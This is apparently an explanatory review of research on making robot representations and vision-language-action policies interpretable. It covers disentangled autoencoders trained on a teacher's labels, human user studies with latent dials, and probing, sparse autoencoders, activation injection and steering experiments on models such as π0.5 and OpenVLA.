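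The researchers then used handwritten digits, which have no list of true factors, and gave each set of dials to a different group of 15 people. With five dials, people solved 38% of the puzzles using an ordinary autoencoder, 40% using a VAE and 62% using a later relative of the β-VAE. They again did best with a representation that had some human input, solving 73% with a version of that last model also trained on labels saying which digit each picture showed. That version had a control for choosing the digit, and all ten people in a separate think-aloud group commented on how much it helped.

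With ten dials, the ordinary autoencoder scored 35% and the model with labels scored 71%. The real gap was probably wider, because the researchers left out anyone who solved none of the seven puzzles. They kept only 42% of the people who tried the autoencoder, compared with 88% for the other model.

Some people succeeded by turning dials at random and watching the match score, especially with the autoencoders. But with the clearer models, people tended to know which dial to turn and in which direction, and they improved more consistently from puzzle to puzzle. They also independently gave many of the dials similar names. One participant understood what some dials did but couldn't put it into words, which suggests that a dimension can be understandable without having a name.

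An easier test missed most of these differences. Ross and colleagues showed people example pictures for a single dial and asked whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. For the curves, people were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The participants matched pictures by eye without trying to understand the dials. Someone who can predict one number in a robot's representation may therefore understand very little about it.

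The main test would be hard to run on most current robots. It needs a decoder to show what each dimension does, and a vision-language-action model normally turns its internal numbers into movements, not pictures. Large robot models also have thousands of dimensions, and Ross and colleagues doubt that people can make sense of a representation with even 100 unless only a few matter at a time.

### Do the axes matter to an expert?

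One could object that an expert with a computer doesn't need readable dimensions, because colour in the rotated layout is just the first number minus the second, divided by √2. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) count a robot's representation as aligned if it is small and a linear formula can recover the person's representation from it. The rotated layout meets both conditions as well as the original does.

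But to find the formula for colour, the expert has to think of colour and collect labelled examples. A readable dial could reveal a factor that nobody thought to look for. An engineer who turned a dial and saw the light from the window change would learn that the sorting arm's network records the lighting. Training can't guarantee such a discovery, though, because a network that learns without labels may spread the lighting over several dials. Engineers can most reliably make dials readable for concepts they already have in mind, and for those a formula might have been enough.

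Giving such concepts their own dimensions is still useful because it can limit the information the arm uses to make a choice. If the part that picks the tray receives only a number for colour and a number for type, and these numbers carry no other information, it can't choose a tray by the light from the window. A formula that recovers colour from a mixed representation doesn't rule this out, because the arm still receives everything else in the mixture. This argument applies only to the part that picks the tray. The part that closes the gripper can use any dimensions that help it hold the ball, even if people can't understand them.

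## Experiments that trained a robot's representation on a teacher's concepts

In 2018, Hristov and colleagues added labels to a β-VAE so that a teacher's concepts had their own dimensions in the model's representation. This was the first direct attempt to build in the two requirements they had set, partly to give a robot and its teacher common ground. Two later papers from Edinburgh extended the method from colours and shapes to object positions and then to a robot's movements.

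The labels came from a single demonstration of the sorting task. The teacher wore an eye-tracking headset and described each step in a sentence. A program parsed each sentence, worked out where the teacher was looking at the time, and cropped a small picture around that point from the headset's video. If the sentence mentioned a red juggling ball, the picture got the labels "red" and "juggling ball". Pictures of the Lego blocks and whiteboard pins got no labels.

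The researchers also told the model which labels belong together. "Red", "blue" and "yellow" form one concept group, and "juggling ball" and "orb" form another. An object can have only one label from each group.

### Tying each concept to one dimension

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = α × (rebuilding error) + β × (prior penalty) + γ × (labelling error)

- The rebuilding error covers every picture, labelled or not, and encourages the encoder to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike.
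- The prior penalty is the β-VAE's charge for information, and it pulls every picture towards zero.
- The labelling error comes from one simple classifier per concept group. Each classifier gets a single dimension, and no two share one. If a classifier gives the teacher's label a probability p, the error is −ln p, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3.

The colour classifier can do well only if the encoder puts information about colour into the one number the classifier receives. According to a theorem by Locatello and colleagues, a network needs outside information to find the factors people have in mind, and the labels supply it.

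The researchers set α to 1, β to 10 or 30, and γ to 10,000, so that the three terms would be similar in size. γ, the weight on labels, is presumably so large because the rebuilding error adds up over 30,000 pixel values, whereas a labelled picture has only two labels. Two of the model's four dimensions belong to concept groups, and the other two are free.

The method is designed to give the representation two properties. Axis alignment means that each concept group corresponds to one dimension. Linear separability within a group means that cut-off values along that dimension can separate the labels, for example with every blue object below zero and every red one above.

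Axis alignment is close to the requirement that people understand the factors of variation, at least for someone who knows the labels. Separability is a weaker requirement than grouping things as people do. If red, yellow and blue lie on a line, one of them has to be in the middle. If it is yellow, the model treats blue as closer to yellow than to red, even if the teacher would disagree. The colours are still separable, so only asking the teacher which two are most alike would reveal the disagreement.

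The classifiers force the colour dimension to encode colour, but they don't stop it from also encoding the lighting, or stop another dimension from encoding colour as well. The prior penalty discourages such duplication but doesn't rule it out. The paper's claim that the classifiers force each dimension to explain only its own concept group is therefore too strong.

### Reporting "unknown"

After training, the program calculates the centre and spread of each label along its dimension. It then measures how far a new object is from each centre, in units of that label's spread, and picks the nearest label. With only this rule, it would have to label a green ball red, blue or yellow.

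The prior penalty makes a way round this possible. It pulls pictures towards zero, and no classifier pushes the unlabelled ones away, so those that don't resemble labelled ones tend to end up between the labelled clusters. The program therefore adds an "unknown" class between each pair of neighbouring labels, whose centre and spread are the averages of theirs.

Suppose blue is centred at −2 and red at 2, each with a spread of 0.5. The unknown class is then centred at 0, with the same spread. An object at 0.3 is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 spreads from the centre of unknown and 1.7/0.5 = 3.4 spreads from the centre of red, so the program labels its colour unknown.

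| Object's position | Spreads from blue | Spreads from unknown | Spreads from red | Reported colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Red |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 6 | Red |

The last row shows that the rule can miss an unfamiliar object. An object at 5 is unlike anything the teacher called red, but red is still the nearest class. The rule detects an unfamiliar object only if the encoder places it between two familiar groups. Training encourages this for the unlabelled objects it includes, such as the Lego blocks, but an object that first appears after training could end up anywhere.

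The method can recognise one concept in an object while marking another as unknown. For example, the program can identify the type of a green juggling ball but report its colour as unknown, so the teacher has to supply only the word for the colour.

### Three tests of recognition

Hristov and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions. Removing the reconstruction error left a classifier trained only on labelled pictures, and removing the labels left an ordinary β-VAE.

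The first two experiments used 3,500 computer-generated pictures of 72 objects, which combined three shapes, three sizes and eight colours. In the first, the labels were red, blue, small and big, so yellow, green and medium-sized objects counted as unknown. In the second, they were square, heart, small and big, so ellipses counted as unknown too. The third used 7,500 pictures of 15 real objects from the sorting task, made by shifting the original pictures and adding noise.

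The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. The F1 score for "red" is high only if the program finds most of the red objects and most of the objects it calls red are red.

| Experiment | Label | Full model | No rebuilding error | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colour and size | Blue | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| | Red | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| | Unknown colour | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | Unknown size | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
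| 2. Shape and size | Heart | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| | Square | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| | Unknown shape | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| | Unknown size | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3. Real objects | Red | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| | Unknown colour | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| | Orb | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| | Unknown type | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

For colour, the full model was much better at recognising what it hadn't been taught. The researchers suggest this is because it also trained on unlabelled pictures, and so could separate them from labelled ones that looked different.

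For shape, by contrast, the version without the rebuilding error did better on hearts, squares and unknown shapes, although according to the paper's summary it was worse at telling known from unknown objects. The full model scored only 0.34 for unknown shapes. About a third of the pictures showed ellipses, so a program that always answered "unknown" would have scored 0.5. One possible reason for the full model's poor result is that changing a square to an ellipse alters few pixels compared with changing its colour or moving it, so the rebuilding error does little to help the model distinguish shapes. If so, the method is least reliable at recognising unfamiliar things when they look similar to familiar ones.

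The β-VAE's low scores are weak evidence of how much it had learned, because the researchers assigned its first dimension to the first concept group and its second to the second. Nothing in its training tied those dimensions to those concepts. The researchers acknowledge this, and use the result to show that without training that does this, someone would have to work out which dimension to use for each concept group.

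The researchers also tested axis alignment directly. Blue objects differ in size and position but hardly in colour, so in latent space they should form a cloud that is thin along the colour axis and wide along the others. For each label, the researchers found the direction in which the cloud was thinnest and checked whether it was parallel to the corresponding axis. It was parallel in both versions trained with labels, but not in the β-VAE.

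In the third experiment, some of the unknown objects had been on the table during the demonstration and others were new. The paper gives one score for all unknown colours and one for all unknown types, so we can't tell how well the model did on the new objects alone.

### From objects to relations and plans

Colour and type describe a single object, but many instructions, such as "put the cube in the bowl", relate two objects. *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration* (Hristov, Angelov and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to six pairs of opposites: left and right, front and behind, above and below, close and far, on and off, and in and out. An encoder represents each object as eight numbers. A second network combines the numbers for two objects into six, one for each pair of opposites, and each of these numbers goes to a classifier, as before.

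In the revised version of the paper, the simulated training data consisted of 1,000 scenes with four objects each. A program labelled the relations between the objects using fixed thresholds. It left unclear cases unlabelled, which made up 40% of all relations and 90% of those for "in" and "out".

The researchers then used the six numbers to turn a recorded demonstration into a plan:

1. Another program marks the objects in each frame, and the model computes the six numbers for each pair.
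2. A statistical test on successive frames finds when an object is moving relative to a reference object.
3. The program converts the moving parts into words, such as "left" followed by "right".
4. It keeps only the steps that occur in every demonstration of the task.

The last step removes incidental details by keeping only what the demonstrations have in common. Suppose a teacher moves a cube from the left of a bowl to its right, passing in front of the bowl the first time and behind it the second. Only "left" and "right" occur in both demonstrations, so the plan omits the route. But if the teacher had happened to pass in front both times, "in front" would stay in the plan as though it mattered.

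On simple back-and-forth movements, the full model identified the moving object correctly 76% to 91% of the time for five of the six pairs of opposites, outperforming all three reduced versions on each. For "in" and "out", it was correct 56% of the time, the lowest of the four versions, while a version trained without labels for the objects' own properties reached 78%. The paper doesn't explain this result. All four versions were trained with the relation labels, so the comparison can't show whether giving each relation its own dimension helped.

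The plans became more accurate as the program got more demonstrations, but they didn't always match the true ones. The researchers attributed the mismatches to objects blocking the camera's view. The method also works only when exactly one sequence of steps achieves the goal.

The final tests used a PR2, a research robot with two arms. A person moved one arm with a virtual-reality controller to put a cube on a cup, turn two cups to face each other, and put a cube in a bowl, doing each task 20 times. A program gave one label, such as "out", to the first two seconds of each recording and its opposite to the last two, so nobody had to label the recordings frame by frame. Another network then learned to predict where the robot's hand should go to achieve a given relation.

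Hristov and colleagues write in their abstract that a PR2 can execute the plans, but they don't report how often the robot got the cube into the bowl. They report the errors in the predicted positions and angles of the hand, measured against ten further demonstrations of each task. The errors were smaller in the respects that mattered for the task. For example, position was more accurate for placing a cube than for turning the cups.

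The network that predicts the hand's position takes as input the relation and all eight numbers describing the object in the hand, including any that have no name. A person who reads the plan "put the cube in the bowl" may therefore not know everything that determined where the hand went.

### From words to movements

Teachers also care about how a robot does something. Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement*, used a PR2 to record 100 demonstrations of dabbing, as if with a sponge, on a table that held a red cube. Each recording contains the angle and effort of seven joints over 240 time steps. Two of the five concept groups described where the robot pressed relative to the cube, and the other three described how it pressed: soft or hard, short or long, and slow or fast.

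Each demonstration had only one label, though a teacher who says "this is how you press softly" may also be pressing slowly without thinking about it. The classifiers ignored the missing labels. Five of the model's eight dimensions corresponded to concept groups, and the other three were free.

In this version, the model can produce movements as well as recognise them. If the user asks for a hard, slow press, the program picks a value typical of "hard" for one dimension and a value typical of "slow" for another, and fills in the remaining dimensions at random. The decoder combines these numbers with a picture of the table and outputs a movement. Because the dimensions are continuous, they can also represent differences between presses with the same label, such as one soft press being softer than another.

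The researchers tested three kinds of network, each with and without labels. The first was an ordinary VAE. The second, an adversarial autoencoder, spreads its latent numbers evenly over a range instead of in a bell curve. The third used categories for some of its latent variables. The networks generated 1,000 movements per label for each of five new pictures. The table, based on Hristov and Ramamoorthy's results, shows how often the movements matched four of the labels.

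| Network | Soft | Long | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 4% | 59% | 93% | 52% |
| VAE with labels | 92% | 90% | 95% | 68% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 98% | 75% | 93% | 64% |
| Adversarial autoencoder with labels | 98% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Network with categories | 26% | 76% | 92% | 77% |
| Network with categories and labels | 84% | 69% | 88% | 74% |

Without labels, the VAE almost always produced a hard press when it should have produced a soft one, and adding labels nearly eliminated this error. But the adversarial autoencoder got soft presses right 98% of the time without labels, and adding them made some of the other results worse.

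Combinations of labels such as "hard, long and fast" test axis alignment because each label controls only its own dimension. Asking for one label at a time doesn't test it, because the program draws all eight numbers from the region where that label's presses lie, which works whichever way the axes point. Only the networks trained with labels could produce combinations reliably. Among these, the one with categories did worst because going from slow to fast changed more than one of its dimensions.

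The researchers also turned the labelled dials of the VAE one at a time. The dials for position changed where the robot pressed and left the effort nearly unchanged, while the dial for soft and hard did the opposite. In a second task, the robot poured into one of two cups. Turning a dial from −2 to 2 gradually moved the pouring from the red cup to the blue one, so a setting halfway between them might make the robot pour onto the table.

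The pouring task also provides evidence that labels can change which information a model uses. With the dials fixed, changing the cups' positions altered the movements produced by the VAE trained with labels more than those produced by the VAE trained without them. The researchers suggest that the unlabelled network made only partial use of the picture and relied on the recorded movements. A network needs information about where the cups are to predict which one the teacher meant.

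### What the scores measured

None of the three papers tested whether people understood the representations. The 2018 scores measured how closely the model's labels matched the teacher's. In 2019, a program supplied the labels for the simulated scenes, and the robot tests measured errors in the position of its hand.

In 2020, the researchers judged the generated movements with hand-written rules, whose thresholds they chose after examining the demonstrations. A press counted as slow, for example, if it took more than 80 time steps to reach full effort. (The printed rules count a press as short if it stays near full effort for *more* than 50 steps, which is presumably a mistake.) Nobody watched a movement and said whether it looked soft. The robot didn't carry out the generated movements, because the researchers considered that beyond the scope of the paper.

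All three models have decoders, so researchers could have asked people to adjust the values in each representation until the output matched a target picture or movement. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, which used this kind of test, people did better with a model trained on labels.

The teacher's words also describe only some of the dimensions. In the pouring task, five of the eight dimensions had no labels, and an expert would have to interpret them like any other network's. The labelled concepts were easy because Hristov and colleagues deliberately chose simple objects whose structure nobody would dispute. People agree less about which objects are fragile, or how close is too close to a person, so two teachers might label such concepts differently.

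The experiments show that a small amount of ordinary teaching can reserve dimensions for chosen concepts, and that this can help a model report what it hasn't been taught. They provide much less evidence that the resulting representation groups things as people do, because the researchers didn't ask anyone which objects or movements were most alike.

### After large pretrained policies

Later research at Edinburgh studied the link between words and the world through dialogue. In *Processing embodied conversation for interactive task learning*, Rubavičius (2025) examined systems that learn from conversation during a task. Rubavičius also wrote related papers with Lascarides and Ramamoorthy.

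Large pretrained policies called vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn words such as "red" from the web, which makes it less necessary to teach a robot what they mean. But this training doesn't reserve a dimension for red, so researchers have to look for the concept afterwards. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that concepts such as "slow" exist inside a VLA and affect how fast its arm moves, although no teacher labelled slow movements for it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) names parts of the internal activity of π0.5, a newer VLA, and checks whether the names still hold on new attempts by a physical robot.

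Other researchers still shape the representation during training, though usually to improve performance. *SALA* (2026) uses latent actions, which are learned codes for what happens in a short video clip. It first trains a network whose codes align with verbal descriptions of actions. That network then acts as the teacher, labeling videos of people and robots, and a robot policy learns to predict the labels. The labels are probabilities over a list of codes, so unlike the 2018 labels, they preserve some information about how similar two actions are. The main benefit is that robots can learn from videos of people, which are cheap to collect. *PoLAR* (2026) is closer to using separate factors, as it divides each latent action into an "extent" and a "mode". Its tests include VLAs and physical robots.

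*ConceptTree* (2026) is probably the current work most similar to the Edinburgh model. It turns camera images into values for named concepts, and a decision tree uses these values to choose the robot's next skill. A person can follow the choice from concept to concept and change it at any of them. In the sorting task, a tree like this might send an object to the red tray if "juggling ball" and "red" are both true.

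This makes the choice of skill readable, but not how the arm carries it out. The names can also mislead if the first part detects a concept from the wrong cue, such as a warm lamp that stood over every red ball in training.

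## Concepts that can be read out of a policy and concepts the policy acts on

Suppose a robot carries coffee past a laptop, and its owner wants it to have the concept of the cup's distance from the laptop. This could mean that one number in the robot's representation stands for that distance, as the Edinburgh researchers arranged for colour. It could mean, less strictly, that a simple formula can calculate the distance from several numbers in the representation. Or it could mean that the distance affects what the robot does, so that the arm swings wide when the laptop is in the way.

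A robot can meet the first two demands and still carry the coffee over the keyboard, because the part that chooses its movements may ignore the distance between them. It can also steer around the keyboard even though no single number represents that distance, if its movements depend on the right combination of numbers.

### Concepts that a formula can recover

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues develop the second demand. They want four things from a robot's representation:

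1. It captures everything about the task that matters to the person. If a sweeping robot's reward counts only the dust it collects, the robot can do best by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again.
2. It leaves out what doesn't matter, so that the robot can't rely on accidental correlations.
3. People can teach it with little time and effort.
4. It lets people interpret the robot and explain what it does.

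A single formula covers the first three. If φ_H(o_H) is the person's representation of what they observe, and φ_R(o_R) is the robot's representation of what it observes in the same situation s, their alignment is

ψ = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × dim(φ_R)

F is a table of weights that turns the robot's numbers into estimates of the person's numbers by multiplying and adding. The first term is the smallest total error that any such table can achieve. The second adds a penalty of λ for each dimension the robot uses. The formula allows only this simple translation because a large neural network might recover the person's concepts even from raw camera images, but it would need a great many labelled examples.

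Bobu and colleagues think the fourth property then comes "almost for free". Once the robot has learned F, it can show the person various situations, each labelled with the robot's estimates of the person's concepts. They add that the person must also be able to understand the translation, perhaps with help from words or pictures.

We can test this claim on the coffee robot. Suppose its owner cares about the cup's tilt, measured in tens of degrees, and its distance from the laptop, measured in tens of centimetres. The robot also uses two numbers, but its axes are the owner's rotated by 45 degrees, so its first number is (tilt + distance)/√2 and its second is (distance − tilt)/√2.

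| Situation | Tilt | Distance | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted 30 degrees, 10 cm away | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| Level, 40 cm away | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Level, 10 cm away | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tilted 30 degrees, 40 cm away | 3 | 4 | 4.95 | 0.71 |

The first number is the same whether the coffee is about to spill on the laptop or is level and well away from it. The second is the same for a level cup near the laptop and a tilted one further off, though someone might take it for a rough measure of safety. Neither number stands for anything the owner would name. Yet tilt and distance can be recovered exactly from the two numbers, since the tilt is (first − second)/√2 and the distance is (first + second)/√2. The robot's alignment is −2λ, the same as it would be with one number for tilt and one for distance.

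In the same paper's survey, Bobu and colleagues rate sets of separately defined features as highly interpretable and learned representations as only possibly interpretable to the system's designer, although the two could have the same alignment score.

The claim is nearly right for an owner who already has tilt and distance in mind. A few labelled examples are enough to find F, and the robot can then display "30 degrees, 10 cm" next to each picture. But this explains only the representation. Suppose the policy learned to keep the cup level but never learned to avoid the laptop. The display would correctly show the distance shrinking to zero as the robot carried the coffee over the keyboard. To explain the movement, we also need evidence about what the policy uses, which the translation doesn't provide.

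### Ways to read and change a network's activity

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) make the problem much bigger. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language part that processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert that generates the movements. At each of its 18 layers, the action expert represents each upcoming action with 1,024 numbers. Researchers mainly use three tools to find human concepts in these numbers.

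A probe usually estimates a concept as w·h + b, where h is the network's activity at some layer, and w and b are weights learned from examples where the concept's value is known. Bobu and colleagues' F is a set of such probes. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses it.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *RoboIRS* that a direction in a policy's internal activity that predicts an outcome need not be one that causes it. They trained probes to predict from π0.5's internal activity whether an attempt would fail, then pushed the activity along the direction the probes had learned while the robot worked. On 15 simulated tasks with altered scenes, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, compared with 44.0% when they pushed in a random direction. But they couldn't tell from the probes which way to push, so they had to find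 out by trial. On six of the tasks, they ended up pushing towards the side that the probe associated with failure, and five of these six improved, one of them from 39% to 90%.

The second tool, the sparse autoencoder, is useful when nobody has a list of concepts to look for. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it usually expands its input, here the network's activity, into several times as many numbers, but allows only a few to differ from zero at once. It approximates the activity as

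h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. If h has 1,024 numbers, there might be 8,192 features, with 64 active at a time. A network may store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Limiting the number of active features encourages each one to stand for one recurring thing. Researchers name a feature by looking at when it is active. They can also multiply its activity by α and add the difference, (α − 1)z·d, back into the network. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 1.5 increases its activity by half.

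A sparse autoencoder can reproduce almost all of a network's activity and still lose something the robot needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained one that captured 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer of OpenVLA. When they ran the robot on the reproduced activity, its success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can make it pick the wrong step, and the errors then build up.

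The third tool is injection. Researchers record all of a layer's activity while the robot does task A, then overwrite the layer's activity with that recording at every time step while the robot does task B in another scene. If the recording contains something like "pick up the object", the robot might apply it to the new scene, but if it contains a particular movement, the robot will repeat that movement whatever is in front of it.

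### What happens to the instruction

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) applied all three tools to five VLAs in more than 420,000 attempts, nearly all simulated. They report that a probe could decode the instruction in every model with over 99% accuracy.

This result is a little weaker than it sounds, because the probes identified the category of instruction, such as correct or empty, which is easier than identifying the object the instruction names. The detailed results also list probes for the instruction or the task in only three of the five models.

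The researchers deleted the instruction to test how much it matters. In the benchmark's "object" tasks, the scene mostly shows what to do, but in its "goal" tasks, ten different goals share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to determine which one to pursue.

| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
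|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | no figure | no figure |

Grant and colleagues conclude that four of the five models rely less on the instruction than on vision when the scene reveals the goal. SmolVLA seems to be the exception, since it failed all 500 object attempts without an instruction. This failure may depend on its training, because a version trained for another benchmark succeeded on 82% of easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one.

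"Less weight than vision" describes OpenVLA-OFT well, but π0.5 lost about two thirds of its successes when the instruction was empty, on tasks where the picture should have been enough. Part of that loss may have occurred because an empty instruction is unlike anything in training. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 97% of 30 attempts.

A further experiment tested whether the network's internal activity from an instruction can determine which task the robot performs. The researchers replaced the instruction with a string of function words of the same length. They then calculated the difference between the network's activity under the true instruction and under the filler, and added it back at one layer of the vision-language part. In π0.5, adding a single direction made the robot complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 12 with no edit and 6 with a random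 direction of the same size. Similar edits succeeded in 93 of 100 attempts with GR00T, 50 of 90 with X-VLA and 26 of 50 with SmolVLA. They had almost no effect with OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts with the edit and 6 of 30 without it.

So in four models, a concept anyone would recognise, namely which task to do, can control behaviour. The edits are also better evidence than the probes are that SmolVLA and X-VLA encode the instruction. But the researchers recorded each edit in the same scene where they used it, and it restored a goal the policy could already carry out. They didn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction.

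The same study found traces of the goal in π0.5's action expert, where they seem to have much less effect on the robot's behavior. The researchers identified the 20 numbers, out of 1,024, that best revealed which of several tasks the robot was doing, and replaced them with the values from a different task. On three of the five pairs of tasks, the robot carried on with its original task and succeeded every time. Swapping 15 numbers linked to the direction of movement had just as little effect, so the swaps may have been too small to show whether the action expert uses the goal.

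### The object and the place where the object used to be

Suppose a cup always stands 40 cm from the robot during training. One network learns to find the cup and reach for it, and another learns to reach 40 cm forward. Both succeed every time. A probe for the distance to the cup will also be right every time in both networks, because the answer is always 40 cm. If someone moves the cup to 55 cm, the first network will reach 55 cm and the second will still reach 40 cm.

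The cup's current position and its usual position are therefore different factors of variation, even though they have the same value in every training example. In real demonstrations the cup's position does vary, but often by only a few centimetres. A feature that researchers have named "cup" could track either factor, and increasing or decreasing its activation in the familiar scene won't show which.

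Grant and colleagues used injection to distinguish concepts that can be read out of a policy from concepts it acts on. They overwrote the last two layers of π0.5's action expert with activity recorded during another task. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of its current task. It completed its current task in only 2.6% of episodes. In a stricter comparison of whole paths, 87% of 338 episodes were closer to the recorded task. Random activity of the same strength disrupted the robot without drawing it towards the recorded task.

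The test was repeated on a real arm, which normally succeeded in 76% of attempts at seven table-top tasks. With activity from a block-stacking task injected, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When the instruction was to stack the blocks and the injected activity came from the toy task, the arm did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and the failures came from trouble grasping the toy. Without injection, it never did the wrong task.

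The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, grasped once and released, closing on empty air unless another block was there to pick up. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. Grant and colleagues describe the injected activity as a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to positions in the workspace rather than to objects.

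This is limited evidence about the ordinary policy, because the researchers overwrote the final layers, leaving the camera input almost no way to affect the movement. They note that, with matching random noise, such an injection reproduces the recorded action exactly. The arm was in effect replaying a recording, so it would go to the old position however well the policy normally tracks objects. When they gave the policy the recorded task's instruction and injected nothing, it reached for the object in its new position.

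The test shows what the activity in those layers stands for. If a probe could read "blue block" from that activity, an engineer might name it after the block and expect it to follow the block around the table, but it didn't. A simulated version of the test that kept part of the live activity gives some further support. When the researchers mixed the recorded and live activity equally, the robot still followed the recorded task in 34 of 35 episodes. With a quarter recorded, it did so in only 4.

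Moving objects without changing the network gives better evidence about the ordinary policy. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when testers changed the objects' positions. In their own tests of one long task, π0.5 failed on all 25 layouts in one range but succeeded on 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. A policy that had learned to find the objects wherever they stood should not have such a gap. However, the real arm did reach for an object that had moved 15 cm, so π0.5 seems to track objects to some extent, depending on its training and the task.

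The injection results also differ between models. A policy unaffected by the injection should score close to 0%, and one that moves aimlessly should score about 50%.

| Model | Followed the injected task, near-ties left out | Near-ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

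X-VLA's first figure excludes the 60% of steps in which its movement resembled both tasks about equally. The second column uses a different measure for X-VLA and GR00T, based on the speed and direction of the robot's hand, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Only the π0.5 result needs almost no qualification.

SmolVLA's two parts responded differently to injection, which its average does not show. Injecting into its action expert redirected the robot 79% of the time, usually to the wrong place, while injecting into its vision-language part did so 26% of the time and tended to make the robot stall. Grant and colleagues therefore suggest to engineers that a robot that moves confidently to the wrong place probably has a fault in its action expert, and that one that never commits to a movement probably has a fault in its vision-language part. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way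 its two parts alternate layer by layer. That is plausible, but the five models also differ in size and training data, either of which could be responsible.

### Features that change how a robot moves

Other researchers have found parts of VLAs that correspond to human concepts and affect what the robot does. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* describes the simplest approach, which needs no extra training. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity. Because the network began as a language model, researchers can work out which words that pattern makes more likely. They selected neurons whose words suggested "slow", "fast", "low" or "high" and held those neurons' activity at a constant value.

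In simulation, the robot's hand moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons kept active than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths in a carrying task. In another task, the arm made only its ordinary movements while the researchers recorded what each set of neurons would have made it do, and the "slow" neurons gave the smallest steps. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, and the researchers suggest that the model may already have treated its ordinary movement as high and fast. Randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than activating the corresponding neurons. The researchers had trained the model on demonstrations that varied in height and speed, so activating the neurons selected among movements already in its training data.

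Swann and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features in π0.5. Grant and colleagues report that Swann's group could change which object a real arm chose when it had no instruction. The choice of object is closer to the concept of an object than speed or height is. Swann's group also separated features that recur across tasks from those tied to particular memorised episodes, and found that more varied training data led to fewer memorised features. This is what one would expect if coordinate-bound movements come from narrow training.

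Jin and colleagues began with behaviour instead of words. A program found the moments when the robot's hand changed course, such as a grasp or a release, and grouped similar moments together. They then looked for features whose activity changed at those moments. In OpenVLA, removing one such feature at a time cut average success from 68% to 49%, while removing randomly chosen features had no effect. In π0.5, removing single features from the vision-language part hardly affected success, but removing a top-ranked feature from the action expert usually reduced it to almost zero.

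A drop to zero after a feature is removed shows that the robot needs the feature, but is weak evidence of what the feature means. Cutting the power cable would also stop the robot from placing the bowl, even though the cable doesn't represent bowls. Jin and colleagues found that removing a feature harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task they had selected it for, which suggests that many of these features belong to mechanisms the tasks share.

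A result is more informative when the task still succeeds and only one aspect of it changes. Strengthening one feature in the action expert by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it still succeeded in all 30 trials. Changing another feature raised the lift in a different task by 7.2 cm, and all 20 trials succeeded. On a real arm told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features in the last layer left the hand further from the correct chips, but the researchers couldn't reliably make the arm choose the other colour.

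Most of these successes involve speed, height and lift, which are properties of the robot's own movement. A person would need features for objects and their relations to correct a robot that is reaching for the wrong cup, but there is less evidence for those features.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi studied objects and relations by changing the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in five ways. They used synonyms, more general words such as "fruit" for "apple", opposite directions such as "right" for "left", names of objects absent from the scene, and no instruction. They then restored the models' original activity layer by layer and measured how this changed the error in the predicted movements.

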